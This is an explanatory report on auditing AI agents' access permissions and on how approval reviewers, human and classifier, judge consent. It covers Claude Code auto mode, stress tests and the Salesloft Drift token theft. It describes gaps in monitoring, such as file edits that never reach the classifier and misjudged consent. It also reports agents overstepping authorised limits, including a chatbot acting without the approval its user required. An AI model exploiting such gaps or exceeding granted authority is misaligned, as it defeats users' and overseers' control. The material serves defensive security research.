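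A user may later need a permission they haven't used yet, so Google Cloud uses a machine-learning model to predict which unused permissions to keep. If people who use permissions A and B often use C as well, the model may keep C for a user who has used only A and B. Google Cloud's documentation gives no error rate for these predictions. They may be less accurate for agents, whose permission use could differ from that of the users in the training data.

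### Estimating needs from code

An auditor can avoid the observation window by checking which permissions a program's code requires. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) does this for 789 public applications built for AWS Lambda, a service that runs short programs on demand. The paper's tool finds each call the code makes to a cloud service, works out which permission the call requires, and compares the required permissions with those the developer granted. A permission used only by a yearly job counts as needed, even if the job hasn't run recently.

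On average, the applications had 418.75 permissions and needed 1.55. Only 47.7% had any excess, and the average was so high because those with wildcards had far more than the rest. Still, 18.8% of the applications had unnecessary permissions that could help an attacker gain further rights. Sharing permissions between functions made the excess worse. In one application, five functions shared six permissions although each needed only one.

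These were ordinary programs, and the method would reveal less about AI agents. It could show which permissions each tool requires, but a language model chooses the tools while the agent runs, so the agent's code doesn't show which tools a task will need.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had too many permissions. A detector that flagged all of these workflows wouldn't show an auditor where to start.

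### When an agent uses permissions it shouldn't have

Checking for unused permissions also misses excess access that an agent does use, such as when the access assistant opens documents it doesn't need to read. Needed permissions can be misused too. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that could use its permission to read email to summarise meeting notes or to extract password-reset links. A record showing only that the agent read email would look the same in both cases.

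A new policy based on an agent's past behaviour can keep permissions that should be removed. If an attacker was already controlling the agent during the observation window, a policy that keeps every permission the agent used will include the ones the attacker needs.

### Following permissions through other agents

An auditor with hundreds of excess permissions to review should begin with those that lead to the most power. This requires the agent's effective permissions, which a program can find in three steps:

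1. Start with the agent's direct permissions.
2. Add whatever these make reachable, including the permissions of roles it can take on, anything it can grant itself, and the permissions of other agents that act on its requests.
3. Repeat step 2 with the enlarged set until nothing new appears.

The process always ends because the set only grows and the company has a finite number of permissions. Agents, roles and permissions form a graph, with an arrow from each one to whatever it makes reachable.

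Consider a company with three agents:

| Agent | Direct permissions |
|---|---|
| Newsletter agent | read staff announcements; file help-desk tickets |
| Help-desk agent | read tickets; send requests to the accounts agent |
| Accounts agent | create accounts; change the members of any group |

The newsletter agent looks harmless, but its effective permissions grow as follows:

| Round | Added to the newsletter agent's set | Reason |
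|---|---|---|
| Start | read announcements; file tickets | it has these directly |
| 1 | read tickets; send requests to the accounts agent | the help-desk agent acts on tickets |
| 2 | create accounts; change the members of any group | the accounts agent acts on the help-desk agent's requests |
| 3 | all administrator rights | the administrators are a group, so it can have itself added |
| 4 | nothing | the process ends |

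Unused-permission analysis would miss this path to administrator rights, since the newsletter agent might use both of its direct permissions every day. A better fix is to prevent the accounts agent from changing the administrators group, which breaks the path for everyone. Stopping the newsletter agent from filing tickets would leave the path open to anyone else who can file them.

Rounds 1 and 2 work only if one agent can get another to carry out its requests, as happened in AppOmni's ServiceNow tests. Round 3 follows from the access rules. A different kind of graph records what agents actually did. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* gives an example in which a malicious text message leads a messaging agent to ask a settings agent to uninstall an application, and the paper's system adds an arrow between the two agents. Such a graph should cause fewer false alarms,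 but it can't show a dangerous path that hasn't been used yet.

*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) points out that simple arrows also can't distinguish an action that needs several approvals from one that needs any one of them. Suppose the accounts agent changes the administrators group only if both the help-desk agent and a manager request it. An arrow from the help-desk agent would exaggerate its power, but leaving the arrow out would hide what an attacker who controlled both could do. The program should instead add administrator rights only when the set contains both approvals. Even then, the approvals may be less independent than they look, for instance if one person administers both systems.

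Revoking a permission may not remove an agent's access if another chain of grants still provides it. *ResidualAuth* (2026) counts an agent as authorised as long as some chain of grants connects it to the original authority. For a single right, each of n agents could receive a grant from that authority or from any of the other n − 1 agents, so there are n² possible grants. A company with 50 agents would have 2,500, so it would need a program to check which chains remain.

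Paths can also form loops. If two agents can each restore the other's permissions, revoking them from one agent at a time achieves little. *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities* (2026) describes groups of privilege levels in which an identity can get from any level to any other, and notes that a standard algorithm finds these groups quickly even in large graphs. According to the paper, loops with irreversible steps are the most dangerous, because an identity may have to gain more privilege temporarily before it can return to a lower level.

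Google Cloud's tool checks for one type of link between accounts. It reports when a service account in one project can impersonate a service account in another, which may let a program move from project to project and gain permissions. The tool gives all these reports its lowest severity rating, so an auditor who handled the most severe findings first would get to them last, even if one of the reported permissions completed a path to administrator rights. It also doesn't recommend removing an impersonation permission that the account is using, because it can't determine whether removal would be safe.

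### Unusual grants

Logs of grants can reveal suspicious changes that a list of permissions can't. A detector learns what is normal for each agent and looks for an unusual grantor, recipient, time or order of events. For example, if the access assistant adds someone to an editing group without first contacting a manager, the sequence is unusual even if the recipient is an employee and the assistant has permission to make the change.

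Some signals that help with human staff are weaker for agents. An administrator who grants access at 3 a.m. may be worth investigating, but an agent might work through its queue all night.

A grant made just after an agent reads outside material could result from prompt injection. That timing would be a useful signal for a coding agent that rarely grants anything, but the access assistant reads a ticket before every grant, so all its grants would be flagged. A more selective rule would flag a grant only if the recipient's name appeared in the outside material and nowhere in the approval. The detector would need logs that link what the agent read to what it did.

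*Evaluating Behavioral Context for Interpretable IAM Policy Risk Scoring in Cloud Environments* (Elsharkawy, 2026) measured how much logs add to an analysis of permissions. The data came from 534 controlled runs in an AWS research account, including 207 pairs in which the permissions and the rest of the account were the same but the behaviour differed. In each pair, one event looked like normal work and the other looked suspicious because of how the actor had signed in, the errors it caused or the sequence of its requests.

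A model that saw only the permissions gave both events in a pair the same score, as it had to. A model that also saw the account's setup and the logs gave the suspicious event a higher score in 200 of the 207 pairs, or 96.6%. Logs therefore contain useful information that the permissions alone do not, but there are several reasons not to treat 96.6% as a detection rate for real attacks:

- Both models learned to predict a priority score that came from a fixed formula. The formula took the sign-in and the timing of activity into account, so the second model was partly learning to reproduce it.
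- The data had only 12 patterns of behaviour. Elsharkawy kept related policies from appearing in both the training and test data but did not separate the behaviour patterns in the same way, so the model had probably seen similar behaviour before.
- Elsharkawy removed the features for an unusual time, an unusual actor and a first-time action because they never varied. The experiment therefore can't show whether these three obvious signals work.

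Elsharkawy also simulated an analyst who had time to review only the highest-scoring events. The table shows how many of the 30 high-priority events the analyst would see.

| Information used for the score | First 10 reviews | First 25 reviews | First 50 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 9 | 20 | 23 |
| Permissions and account setup | 7 | 20 | 30 |
| Permissions, account setup and logs | 10 | 24 | 28 |

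Logs helped an analyst who had time for 10 or 25 reviews. With time for 50, the analyst would have found 28 of the 30 events using the logs and all 30 without them.

### Grants that add up across sessions

An attacker can avoid an obviously unusual grant by spreading an attack over several sessions. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, tested whether language models could detect such attacks. One detector judged each session separately, and another read all the incoming messages together. Both were tested on attacks diluted by other messages, and then on attacks rewritten so that no single session gave them away. Each detector's recall (the share of attacks it caught) fell by about half on the second set.

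Unsurprisingly, the first detector struggled. Access to the evidence wasn't enough for the second, which had all the messages and could easily fit them in the model's context window. A third detector gave the model only the most suspicious fragments, up to 50 of them, and caught more attacks than the other two on both sets.

Each set had only 54 scenarios, including harmless ones, and all the detectors used models from Anthropic's Claude family. Azarafrooz, who works for Intrinsec AI, warns against using the results to estimate performance on real traffic. The benchmark covers many types of attack and doesn't isolate permission grants.

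Lasting grants should be easier to add up than messages, because the permissions remain in place. Suppose an outsider joins one harmless-looking group in March, another in May and a third in July, and the three together provide a path to the payroll file. A detector that recalculates the outsider's effective permissions after every grant will find that path in July, even if it has no record of the March ticket. This wouldn't work if each permission expired before the next grant, because the outsider could copy something useful each time and never hold all three permissions at once.

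### The Salesloft Drift tokens

In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens to take data from companies that had connected Drift, an AI chatbot for websites, to Salesforce, where they kept customer records. CyberScoop quotes a Google analyst who said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports that Drift's owner, Salesloft, said the attackers had got into its GitHub account between March and June. They then entered Drift's AWS environment and obtained the tokens that its customers had authorised, so they did not need to deceive the chatbot.

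*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the attack, reports that the attackers exported large amounts of data from at least 8 to 18 August. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access tokens and the refresh tokens used to get new ones. Google later found that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift's email integration and used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The email tokens only worked for accounts connected to Drift, so the attackers couldn't use them to reach other accounts in the same company.

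Neither of the main methods for finding excess would have helped much here. Drift's connection to Salesforce would normally have been in use, so it would not have looked abandoned, and the attackers didn't need a new grant. A narrower scope would have limited the theft, but Google doesn't specify how much access each customer had given Drift, how much the chatbot needed, or how many customers could have chosen one without losing features they used.

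The attackers' behaviour did leave signs:

- Some requests came through Tor, a network that hides a user's location.
- The software making the requests identified itself by unusual names, one of which suggested that it collected data from several organisations.
- The attackers counted a company's accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, and ran queries for large numbers of records.
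- They deleted their query jobs afterwards, but the logs survived.

Some of these signs are much stronger than others: a chatbot provider has little reason to connect through Tor, but a legitimate reporting tool might count records or export them in bulk. Google compiled the list after investigating the theft, so it shows what customers could have looked for, but not whether anyone would have noticed in time. Google also advises reviewing unusual activity by the Drift connection user, and a company needs the inventory to know that this user exists and what it normally does.

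The theft also exposed permissions that wouldn't appear in a graph built from access rules. The attackers searched the stolen data for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. If an employee had pasted an AWS key into a support case, anyone who could read the case could also use the key. An auditor would have to search the records for such secrets to find that access.

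Revoking Drift's tokens did not disable any keys the attackers had already copied. Salesloft's notice of 20 August asked customers to reconnect Drift and Salesforce but did not mention that anyone had stolen tokens, according to Krebs on Security (2025). A customer who relied on that notice alone would have had no reason to replace passwords and keys stored in Salesforce until Google published its warning six days later.

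## How people and models judge whether a grant was authorised

A grant can be valid and narrow even though nobody consented to it. Suppose an AI assistant that manages access gives a new analyst read access to a contracts folder for ninety days. The grant looks harmless, but it is authorised only if someone with the right to decide agreed to it.

A reviewer therefore has to establish who asked for the grant, what they asked for, and whether their consent covers this recipient, folder, level of access and period. The table lists four things in the records that a reviewer might mistake for consent.

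| What the records contain | Why it does not authorise the grant |
|---|---|
| A ticket in which the analyst asks to read the contracts | She may ask, but only her manager may approve |
| The manager's approval for her to read the sales reports | It covers a different folder |
| The manager's approval last month for a colleague to read the contracts | It covers a different recipient |
| A message from the manager asking whether she needs the contracts | It is a question |

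### People reviewing one prompt after another

The person who gave the agent its task is the obvious reviewer, because they know what they meant. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how well people do this job. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran in either case.

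The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and allowed 6 that testers rejected.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A second check by a person would have added very little here. If the testers had reviewed only the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, and had responded in the same way, they would have stopped six more, raising the total stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

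People who approve many harmless prompts tend to stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. Early in a session, testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts they rejected about 5%, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Fatigue may explain this decline, but not the low starting rate. Some testers may not have understood the commands, and others may not have cared what happened in a test environment that held none of their own work.

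Anthropic, which makes auto mode, commissioned the study. The study doesn't report how many harmless commands each reviewer stopped, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, so a reviewer could recognise them without working out what the user had authorised. The contracts grant, by contrast, doesn't look dangerous. The study is good evidence that auto mode notices danger far more often than people clicking through prompts do, but it is weak evidence about which of them judges consent better.

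Anthropic's usage figures point to the same inattention. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts (an earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%), but they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Users may also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring another design. Still, the contrast suggests that people think harder about a whole task than about its fiftieth command. A company could therefore list every proposed grant in the plan, although Anthropic didn't test whether people would catch more bad grants that way.

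Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so the rates across all sessions could differ.

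### What auto mode's reviewer receives

Auto mode's reviewer is a classifier, a model that sorts each proposed action into "allow" or "block". It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described its design. Many actions never reach it:

- Actions that only read or search go ahead, as do those that a user's narrow allow rules cover.
- Edits to files inside the project folder go ahead, on the reasoning that the user can review them through version control, which records every change to the code.
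- Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands and calls to outside services.

An agent usually makes a grant through a shell command or an outside service, so most grants should reach the classifier.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes tool outputs, such as the contents of files and web pages, because they could contain an attacker's text. A separate filter scans those outputs and warns the agent about anything that looks like a hidden instruction.

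Removing this material also removes evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that if a user never named a particular computing job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or invented it. The same problem arises with the recipient of a grant. Suppose an administrator tells the access assistant to work through its queue of tickets. The manager's approval and an outsider's false ticket would both reach the assistant through its tools, so a classifier of this design would receive neither. It couldn't tell a recipient the manager had approved from one the outsider had named. To do so, it would need the separate record of approval that Vuppala proposes.

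Anthropic also tested the classifier with two other combinations of inputs. When it also received the agent's messages and the tools' output, it did worse on real cases of overreach. When it received only the agent's actions, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had clearly asked for. The user's words therefore help the classifier approve legitimate requests, but it can also misread them as consent.

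### Rules about danger and rules about consent

The classifier first compares an action with more than twenty block rules, which fall into four groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Destroying or leaking data | mass deletion of cloud storage; sending internal data outside |
| Weakening security | switching off logs; installing login keys; changing the agent's own permission settings |
| Trusting what the agent has no reason to trust | running code from an outside repository; searching for usable passwords |
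| Avoiding review or affecting other people | releasing software without the usual checks; changing shared resources |

The second group bears most directly on grants. Installing a login key, for example, gives lasting access to whoever holds the matching one.

If a rule applies, the classifier checks for an exception, such as installing software that the project already lists as required. It then checks whether the user authorised the action. Under Anthropic's instructions, anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to clean up some branches (separate lines of work on the same code) doesn't authorise deleting them in bulk, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question. By these standards, the billing request described earlier authorised only read-only access.

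Anthropic reports that it later added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request. The category covers sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and companies can add their own rules. A company could, for example, forbid an agent from creating administrators. With such a rule, the classifier doesn't have to judge whether the user consented, but someone has to make legitimate exceptions by hand.

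Delegation makes consent harder to trace. When one agent gives part of a task to another, its instruction takes the place of a user's message, so whatever the second agent does can look fully authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the instruction when the first agent sends it, while the classifier can still compare it with what the user wrote. The same classifier checks the second agent's actions, then reviews the complete history when the work comes back. By then it can only attach a warning, which doesn't reverse a grant the second agent has already made.

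### Fewer false alarms and more misses

The classifier runs in up to two stages. The first outputs yes or no without reasoning, and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons step by step over the same information before deciding. Anthropic measured the errors after each stage.

| | False positive rate, 10,000 real actions | Miss rate, 52 real cases of overreach | Miss rate, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
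|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage withdrew about 95% of the false alarms, reducing them from roughly 850 to 40 per 10,000 actions. It also withdrew about 11% of the correct alarms on real overreach, so the miss rate rose. An agent can usually recover from a false alarm, because it receives the reason for the block and can try another route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode escalates to the user.

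The 17% miss rate comes from nine misses in only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards. It therefore leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, and a small, unneeded grant is easy to overlook. The false positive rate is based on many more actions, but they all came from Anthropic's own employees, whose work may not resemble that of other companies.

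Anthropic found that in most of the misses, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. In one example, the user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR", a proposed change to some code. The classifier took this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the code's recorded history, although the user had never mentioned one. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session, and the classifier treated that as permission for the new one.

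The manager's approvals in the first table can lead a reviewer to make the same mistake. Each concerns the right kind of decision, so a reviewer who looks for signs of approval will find one. To avoid this, the reviewer has to compare the approval with the grant part by part, as in the billing example. Anthropic tried to correct the problem by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no change that did more good than harm.

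According to Anthropic, a 17% miss rate is a substantial improvement for users who would otherwise switch off all checks, but arguably worse for those who carefully review every action. The later study is consistent with this, since few of its testers appear to have reviewed carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

In a later round of adversarial testing with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

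### A stress test with ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a much higher miss rate. They gave Claude Code 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart faulty services or delete stored files. Each request authorised a specific set of targets, and the researchers placed similar targets beside them. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel an old job for ticket 4812 when the list also contained a job for ticket 4819.

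The requests varied in how direct the instruction was, how many targets the wording might match, and how much harm a mistake could do. The agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 state-changing actions.

| | Unauthorised actions | Authorised actions |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 27 | 22 |
| Auto mode allowed | 115 | 89 |
| Total | 142 | 111 |

The miss rate was 81.0% (115 of 142), and the false positive rate was 19.8% (22 of 111). With all checks switched off, the agent completed 29.7% of the tasks safely. Auto mode raised this only to 32.8%.

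Many of the misses involved actions that the classifier never received. The test environment's lists of jobs and stored files were in the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it often edited the list instead, and auto mode allows such edits without sending them to the classifier. This happened with 93 of the 253 actions, of which 51 were unauthorised. Ji and colleagues don't regard this as an attempt to evade the classifier, since the agent was using whatever tool was available.

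A company that keeps its access lists as text files in a code repository could create the same gap. If the access system reads the file directly, editing the file grants the access, and auto mode's classifier would never receive the edit. If a colleague has to review each edit before it takes effect, the company still has a chance to catch an unauthorised grant.

The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it did receive. It blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised ones and 31.9% of the authorised ones, so a block gave almost no indication of whether the user had consented. It did somewhat better on requests to cancel jobs, where it blocked 15 of 30 unauthorised actions and 6 of 17 authorised ones.

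When a mistake could do more harm, the classifier became stricter without becoming more accurate. The table covers all 253 actions, including the edits.

| Potential harm | Unauthorised actions blocked | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 of 67 (12%) | 6 of 65 (9%) |
| High | 19 of 75 (25%) | 16 of 46 (35%) |

This supports Anthropic's diagnosis that the classifier recognises danger but misjudges consent. In most of these tasks, authorised and unauthorised actions looked equally dangerous. For example, cancelling one job is as drastic as cancelling another, and only the user's request shows which cancellation was authorised. Indirect wording doesn't seem to have been the main cause, because the miss rate was 80.8% for the most direct instructions and 87.8% for the least direct, with a low of 72.7% in between.

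Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81.0% directly with Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic used overreach from ordinary work, whereas the stress test deliberately put authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. Anthropic has also strengthened the classifier since the April 2026 test. A Claude model decided which actions were authorised, and a human reviewer agreed with it on 44 of a sample of 50 actions.

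A queue of access requests is probably more like the stress test than like everyday programming. Folders have similar names, two employees may share a surname, and a grant to the wrong employee looks just like a grant to the right one. An access assistant's miss rate may therefore be higher than 17%, although neither test measured grants separately.

Ambiguous instructions also cause problems outside Claude Code. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents on harmless but incomplete requests and found that they went beyond the user's intended limits across several models and agent programs.

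### When the command conceals its effect

A reviewer can't decide whether consent covers an action without knowing what the action does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears temporary build files. What it deletes depends on a separate file in the project, so the same user request and command text can remove only the temporary files in one project but the source code and its history in another.

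To measure the problem, researchers built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. They then tested a reviewing model, giving it different kinds of information.

| What the reviewing model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins with a wrongful block |
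|---|---|---|
| The command alone | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The full conversation and a prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The full conversation and the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Showing the reviewer the conversation made it more suspicious of both dangerous and safe commands. Adding predicted effects reduced harm further but did not reduce wrongful blocks. The reviewer could tell dangerous commands from their safe twins only when it received the observed effects. The researchers' system, Caper, records these effects by running each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, and restores the earlier state if the reviewer rejects the command.

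The researchers also compared Caper with auto mode inside Claude Code, using the same agent and reviewing model for both. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks under auto mode and 6.9% under Caper. The reviewing model came from OpenAI and wasn't the one Anthropic uses, so the 62.7% figure doesn't measure auto mode as customers receive it. The researchers designed the tasks to hide harm from anyone who reads only the command, which favours their own system.

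None of these tasks involved granting a permission, but a grant can go unnoticed in the same way. A command that installs a new version of a program may also apply a settings file that gives the program a broader role. Running the command first would be harder in that case. Caper can only undo changes inside its isolated copy, so it switches off network access, and a change to a cloud role would show up only as a failed attempt to connect. The company would need to calculate the effect of the new role without applying it, for example with the solver described earlier.

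Observing a command's effects doesn't settle whether the user agreed to them. A reviewer who knows exactly which role the command would assign still has to compare that role with the request, and can make the same mistake about consent as before.

### Predicting consent from earlier choices

Another approach is to ask the user less often and predict their answers instead. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tested whether a model can learn from a person's past decisions. They recruited 205 people in the United States and asked them to imagine training a personal assistant. Participants answered 20 questions about sharing data with tools, on topics such as travel, health and finance. For each item of data, they could choose to always share it, share it this time, refuse this time, or never share it. Five questions included data that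 the task didn't need.

The prediction model combined a language model with a second program. The language model received the person's earlier decisions and details such as age group and trust in AI. The second program looked for participants who had made similar choices and passed on its most confident recommendations. The researchers trained the system on some of the questions and tested it on the rest.

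| Setting | Accuracy | Share of requests decided |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier decisions from this person | 66.9% | 100% |
| Decisions on 1 to 4 earlier questions | 77.7% | 100% |
| All available earlier decisions | 85.1% | 100% |
| All available earlier decisions, confident predictions only | 94.4% | 25.9% |

Participants had allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests in the data, so a program that approved everything would have been right 69.3% of the time. The model did slightly worse than that when given no earlier decisions and clearly better when given all of them. A system that acted only on confident predictions would leave about three-quarters of the requests for the user to decide.

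Accuracy also doesn't distinguish sharing data against a participant's wishes, which is the more serious error, from withholding data they agreed to share. The full model would have shared data in 15.2% of the cases where the participant had refused (its miss rate as a detector of unwanted sharing) and withheld it in 14.8% of the cases where the participant had agreed (its false positive rate). It did worst on sensitive items that people disagree about, with an accuracy of 59.1% for payment details. For one participant whose choices differed greatly between topics, it was right only 49.0% of the time.

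The test left out every answer in which a participant chose to share or refuse only once, because the model needed clear examples of lasting preferences. But those participants wanted the assistant to ask them again next time, so these are the cases in which predicting an answer would most clearly override the user's wishes.

Past choices may also be too generous. When the task didn't need a piece of data, participants still shared it about 78% of the time if they mistakenly believed it was necessary, and about 38% of the time if they recognised that it wasn't. A model that predicts such choices perfectly would reproduce this oversharing. The answers were also hypothetical, and people might be more careful with their own passport numbers.

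Anthropic counts it as an error when its classifier treats one approval as consent to a similar action, but a prediction model makes that inference by design. These positions are compatible if they apply to decisions with different stakes. Wrongly inferring that someone who shared their film preferences yesterday will share them today does little harm. But inferring that a manager who let one analyst read the contracts would let another do so gives the second analyst lasting access that nobody approved. Wu, Yang and colleagues studied only decisions about sharing the user's own data, and they recommend leaving uncertain cases to the user. For grants to other people, a prediction seems more useful for deciding which requests need closer review than for approving them.

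### What users can specify, inspect and revoke

Reviewers would have less to infer if users could state their limits clearly in advance. Many Claude Code users try to do this by writing rules such as "never commit secrets" in an instruction file that the agent reads. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared such security rules with Claude Code's built-in controls. By the strictest human standard, only 4.4% of the rules had a built-in control that could enforce them. The agent may well follow the others, but nothing forces it to. A permission rule can block a particular command, file or web address, but it can't inspect a file's contents or check whether a colleague has approved a change.

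*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed systems that let individual users influence what an agent may do. Six accept rules in ordinary language, and five others predict suitable rules from the user's request or the agent's situation. Some offer a fixed menu, like the permission screens on a phone, and one lets users write their own code. Twelve apply their rules without asking a model to judge each action, which makes the results more predictable. None of the 21 combines predictable enforcement, little effort for the user and rules with a precise formal meaning.

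Only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Two other systems turn a user's decision about one action into a lasting rule, with no way to prevent or reverse this. A user who approves an action in a hurry could therefore create a standing permission without separately deciding to grant one.

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. These generally made permissions easier to change than the research systems did, but each had limits.

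| Agent | What the user could specify | What the user could not control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | whether a model sometimes gave the approval instead |
| Claude Cowork | access to particular folders | the access that an old session kept |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | approval for each action | approval in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | nothing for its remote browser | which actions needed approval |
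| Codex | whether a model reviewed actions | which tools the model reviewed |

The Claude chatbot provides the clearest example of a decision the user couldn't inspect. With "Needs approval" selected, it created an email draft without asking. A browser log showed that the system had marked the action as not requiring approval, and Claude said afterwards that it had inferred permission from the request. A user who chose this setting would expect to make that decision, even though the inference may have been reasonable given that the researchers had assigned an email task. The user could prevent automatic approvals only by blocking the tool completely. Claude's explanation is weak evidence of what happened, because a model can give a plausible reason that had no part in its decision.

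Codex's setting for review by a model was more transparent. It was visible, off by default and easy to switch off again, but it applied to every tool in the session at once. These products change quickly, so some of these findings may already be out of date. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most of its Claude apps on individual and team plans.

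Choosing the reviewer is a powerful permission, and Claude Code limits who can do it. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan now start in auto mode by default, but a project's own settings file can't select that mode. If the file contains a setting to turn off permission checks, the session starts with manual approval instead. An attacker who can edit the project therefore can't use this setting to remove the reviewer.

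Folder access in Claude Cowork was the hardest to withdraw. New sessions started without it, but old ones stayed in the app's history and regained access when someone reopened them. Michael and Roesner found no way to revoke it permanently within the app, so users had to use the computer's own file controls, where available, or uninstall the app.

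## Weighing false alarms against missed attacks

Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 grants a year and 10 of them are harmful, a base rate of 0.1%. A detector checks each grant before it takes effect and either flags it or lets it through. The table shows the four possible outcomes and the expected number of each, using the error rates Anthropic measured for auto mode's quick first stage alone and then for both stages together.

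| Outcome | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful grant flagged | 9.34 | 8.30 |
| Harmful grant let through (a miss) | 0.66 | 1.70 |
| Legitimate grant flagged (a false alarm) | 849 | 40 |
| Legitimate grant let through | 9,141 | 9,950 |

Some counts are fractional because they are averages over many such years. The first stage alone catches more of the harmful grants than both stages together, but only about 9 of its 858 flags are correct, a precision of 1%. With both stages, 8.3 of 48 flags are correct, a precision of 17%.

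### Precision and the base rate

Precision follows from Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of a flag given a harmful grant into the probability of a harmful grant given a flag. If p is the base rate, m the miss rate and f the false positive rate, then

precision = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f].

The numerator is the share of all grants that are harmful and flagged, and the denominator is the share that are flagged, whether harmful or not. For both stages together, this gives 0.00083 / (0.00083 + 0.003996), so 17% of flagged grants are harmful. This share is low even with a false positive rate of 0.4%, because there are 999 legitimate grants for every harmful one.

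The second stage prevents about 809 false alarms a year but lets through 1.04 more harmful grants. Using the first stage alone is therefore better only if a missed harmful grant is more than about 778 times as bad as a false alarm (809 / 1.04). Both this ratio and precision depend heavily on the base rate.

| Base rate | Precision, first stage alone | Precision, both stages | False alarms a miss must cost before the first stage alone pays |
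|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 68% | 77 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1% | 17% | 778 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 2% | 7,788 |

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this reasoning to computer security. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring the rarity of what it detects. Axelsson imagined a small network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only one harmless event in 100,000, only about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, there would be about 100 false alarms a day and precision would fall to about 2%.

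These were assumptions, and Axelsson also had no experiments on how many false alarms security staff would tolerate. In a longer version from 2000, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, he therefore drew on research on people who monitor power stations, paper mills and ships. It suggested that most of them would stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings were false. By that standard, a security officer would ignore both detectors in the example, since 83% of the flags are false even with both stages. Auto mode can work at this precision because most of its flags go back to the agent, so no person has to investigate them.

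### How far the borrowed rates can be trusted

Anthropic measured these rates on agent actions of all kinds, so they may not hold for grants. The 17% also comes from only 52 cases. Its 95% interval is roughly 9% to 30%, so the company might expect one to three misses among its ten harmful grants.

The comparison between the two settings is even less certain, because it depends on about five of those 52 cases, those that the first stage flagged and the second stage cleared. Five in 52 gives an interval of about 4% to 21% for the extra misses, so the figure of 778 could plausibly be from about 400 to 1,900, even if the base rate were exactly right.

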